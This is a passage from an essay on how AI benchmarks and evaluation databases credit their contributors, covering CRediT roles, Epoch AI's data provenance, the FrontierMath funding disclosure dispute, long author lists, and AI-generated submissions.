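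The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam could run a better test with data they already have, by comparing error rates in questions from people with one accepted question and people with ten or more. A higher rate among the prolific writers would suggest that rewarding volume had lowered quality, though these writers may also differ in their fields and experience.

### Credit for checking and maintaining

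CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, is a standard list of 14 roles that many journals use to describe what each author did. The roles are conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing the draft. One person can have several roles, and journals can record whether each contribution was leading, equal or supporting. The table matches the credit that three evidence bases offer to the closest CRediT roles.

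| Work | Closest CRediT role | Every Eval Ever | Humanity's Last Exam | Epoch AI's model database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying items | Investigation or data curation | File history, contributor list, possible co-authorship | Co-authorship and prizes | Acknowledgements for staff and collaborators |
| Finding errors | Validation | File history for whoever submits the correction | A separate group of authors for auditors | None stated |
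| Reviewing submissions | Validation | None stated for volunteer reviewers | No separate group of authors | None stated |
| Maintaining the resource | Data curation, software or project administration | Same as for supplying items | First place in the author list | Acknowledgements |
| Supplying upstream data | Resources, at a stretch | Source organisation named in the record | Not applicable, since questions had to be original | Upstream lists thanked together |

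Credit based on file history misses people who only give advice. If a user reports a wrong score in a discussion and a maintainer submits the corrected record, only the maintainer appears in the history. Feedback on the record format is also missing from the history. Batzner and colleagues received comments from about 150 researchers while designing the format, so at least 100 of those researchers are not among the 48 authors.

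The amount of data someone supplies doesn't decide authorship either. The website alphaXiv is the source of 162,616 runs in Every Eval Ever, but no author lists it as an affiliation. Chang Liu's Lab is the source of 238 runs, and a Chang Liu is among the authors. A reasonable explanation is that supplying data for others to collect takes less effort than preparing records for the repository. The alphaXiv scores come from other people's papers, so many of the people who first ran the tests are even further removed from the repository.

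CRediT would make some of this work visible. A person who spent a month checking answers could have "validation" listed beside their name, and a hiring committee could distinguish that from writing one question. But "validation" covers both a five-minute review and a complete replication, and journals normally assign the roles only to authors. A user who reports one serious error would still depend on the acknowledgements for credit.

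Maintainers can also earn credit by publishing papers about their tools. The NeurIPS (2026) evaluations and datasets track accepts protocols, tools and documentation practices as well as data, and submissions don't have to introduce a new model. Publishing papers works well for crediting people who launch a resource, but less well for those who keep it accurate over the next five years, because routine corrections seldom amount to a new paper.

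### From an upstream list to a published chart

Suppose one of Epoch AI's collectors finds a language model in a directory kept by Stella Biderman, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI. The collector looks up the model's paper, enters the details and adds a compute estimate. A journalist later downloads the data and draws a chart.

| Stage | Names a reader can see |
|---|---|
| Biderman's directory | Biderman |
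| The model's row in the database | The model's developer and the authors of its paper |
| Epoch AI's acknowledgements page | Biderman and 32 collectors, with no link to particular rows |
| A chart that uses the suggested citation | Epoch AI |

Biderman's name first disappears when the collector creates the row. Epoch AI's older contributor guide has a field for each model's authors and explains which form of a researcher's name to use. It has no field for the person who entered the model or the list where they found it. One field records when somebody last changed the row, but not who changed it.

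Owen and Rahman restore some of the credit in their acknowledgements by thanking Biderman and other list-makers, such as Terry Um and Alan Thompson, by name. The 32 collectors named in the current version of the guide include all 21 from the older one, so people seem to keep their credit after newer collectors arrive. But Owen and Rahman thank Papers with Code and Metaculus only as organisations, without naming the volunteers who built those collections.

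Descriptions of benchmarks also leave out contributors' names. On its page about Humanity's Last Exam, Epoch AI names the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI as creators but describes the question writers as "nearly 1,000 subject-matter experts". A short description can't list them all, but it could link to a page that does.

Losing these names also makes errors harder to trace. If a collector misread several papers, or an upstream list had the wrong release dates, a maintainer would want to find every affected row. With fields for the upstream list and the collector, the maintainer could do this in one search. The EvalEval Coalition's converter for Hugging Face similarly includes a link back to the full record.

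Crediting upstream work depends mostly on custom, because a licence doesn't guarantee it. The Creative Commons Attribution licence requires users to credit the creators the licensor identifies, link to the licence and mention any changes. Epoch AI asks users to credit "the source and authors", but its suggested citation gives the organisation as the only author, so a newspaper that prints "Epoch AI" below a chart has followed that citation. In the United States, copyright also doesn't protect single facts such as a parameter count, so a collector who takes one from a list usually has no legal duty to credit whoever found it.

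Citations also need to identify the version of the data. Epoch AI updates its download every day, so the access date in the suggested citation is little help unless somebody kept that day's copy. The suggested title has also changed, from "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning" (with the year 2022) in January 2024 to "Data on AI Models" (with the year 2025) by June 2026. Anyone who counts citations of only one title will underestimate how much people use the database.

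Many data archives give each release its own permanent identifier, so authors can cite the exact version they used and the archive can list that version's contributors. The identifiers in Every Eval Ever let an analyst cite a single result. Corrections leave the original record in place, so the contributor of that record keeps the credit.

### The FrontierMath funding dispute

Contributors may also care about who pays for a benchmark and who will see their work. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in online editors, so that the problems would not leak. Many did not know that OpenAI was funding the project or would have access to most of the problems and solutions.

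The first version of the FrontierMath paper, from November 2024, did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of about 25%, compared with 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI updated the paper at about the same time to thank OpenAI for its support. A contractor for Epoch AI then wrote *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which argued that contributors should have known, before they agreed to take part, how a developer might use their work. The contractor also believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known about the funding. Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's access.

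Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied to the post and called the lack of transparency a mistake. Epoch AI had told some but not all of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, and had not named the laboratory. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

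In a later statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI placed less blame on the contract. It acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it had needed permission only to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. The two accounts are compatible if the contract kept OpenAI's name secret but allowed Epoch AI to say that the sponsor was an AI company. In that case, Epoch AI could have told every contributor this from the start.

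According to the statement, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. For that set, OpenAI would receive only the problems. Besiroglu had earlier overstated this by describing the set as unseen by OpenAI. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

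OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3 but had received no answer by publication. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a ban on training would not stop OpenAI from testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping the methods that scored best, which could give it an advantage over its competitors.

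One commenter agreed that Epoch AI had made a mistake, but thought it mattered more that the public could see how quickly models were improving. That is a reason to build the benchmark, but it does not justify withholding information about OpenAI's access from the people who wrote it, because they needed that information to weigh the access against the public benefit.

Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems, so the new policy would apply to the same sponsor. Other maintainers could put this information in the call for contributions, so people can read it before they start work.

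### Long author lists and responsibility for errors

Long author lists credit people who would otherwise go unnamed. If Humanity's Last Exam had listed only its organisers as authors, they would have received the academic credit for questions that nearly 1,000 other people wrote. Offering authorship can also attract specialists who would not write a difficult question for a small chance of winning $500.

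But the credit is hard to interpret. If 1,000 later papers cite the exam, every author's citation count rises by 1,000, whether they wrote one question or 14. Dividing those citations equally among 1,000 authors would give each of them one, which still ignores the difference in their work. Listing how many questions each person wrote would be more informative than either number.

Authorship normally carries responsibility as well. Under the widely used rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, authors must make a substantial contribution, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and accept accountability for the whole work. A historian who wrote one question for Humanity's Last Exam can't realistically vouch for the chemistry questions, and most of the exam's authors could not practically check more than a few of its answers.

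It makes more sense for contributors to answer for their own items and for organisers to answer for the selection, the review and the final paper. The organisers could then ask the writer of a disputed question to defend or correct it, without expecting the other authors to investigate. The same division would suit FrontierMath, where only Epoch AI knew the full terms of the contract. If some of the paper's authors did not know who was funding the project, they approved the paper without information they needed to judge it.

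### Anonymous contributors and AI-generated submissions

Many people who wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam chose to remain anonymous. They may have employers who restrict outside work, or may not want to be publicly linked to an AI project. Anonymity does little harm to a benchmark if reviewers can check an answer against its sources. It matters more for a compute estimate based on private information, because readers can't judge whether an anonymous source had access to that information or had an interest in the result.

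Anonymous contributors may be unable to author conference papers. NeurIPS requires every author to have a profile on OpenReview, the website that manages its submissions. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology, also asks for accurate affiliations, career status and email addresses. These details help organisers find conflicts of interest and fake accounts. Maintainers of an evidence base could collect the same information privately and publish only a pseudonym, but contributors would have to trust the maintainers to keep the information secret.

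Language models make submissions much faster to produce. If the hasty writer in the earlier example used one to cut the time per question from an hour to six minutes, 20 hours would yield 200 submissions. At the same acceptance and error rates, 30 would be accepted and 12 of those would have wrong answers. Both the reviewers' work from this one person and the reward for volume would be ten times as large.

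ACL Rolling Review limits each author to 20 submissions, at most five of them as first or joint first author, and penalises systematic spamming. It also expects people to help with reviewing. A benchmark could similarly limit how many questions a contributor may have under review and ask frequent contributors to check other people's questions. A limit reduces the number of submissions but does not improve individual questions, and it works only if people can't open several accounts.

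Publishers mostly agree that a language model can't be an author. The medical editors' committee and *Nature* both exclude AI tools because a tool can't accept responsibility for the work, and both expect authors to disclose substantial use. Evidence bases can apply the same rule to data. For example, Epoch AI disclosed that it used GPT-4.1 to label number formats but did not list the model as a collector, and its staff remain responsible for the errors.

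Disclosure also helps maintainers find mistakes. If a record names the model and the version of the instructions that produced a value, maintainers who discover a systematic error can recheck every value from that source. A contributor who submits AI-generated work as their own withholds this information, even if the answer is right.
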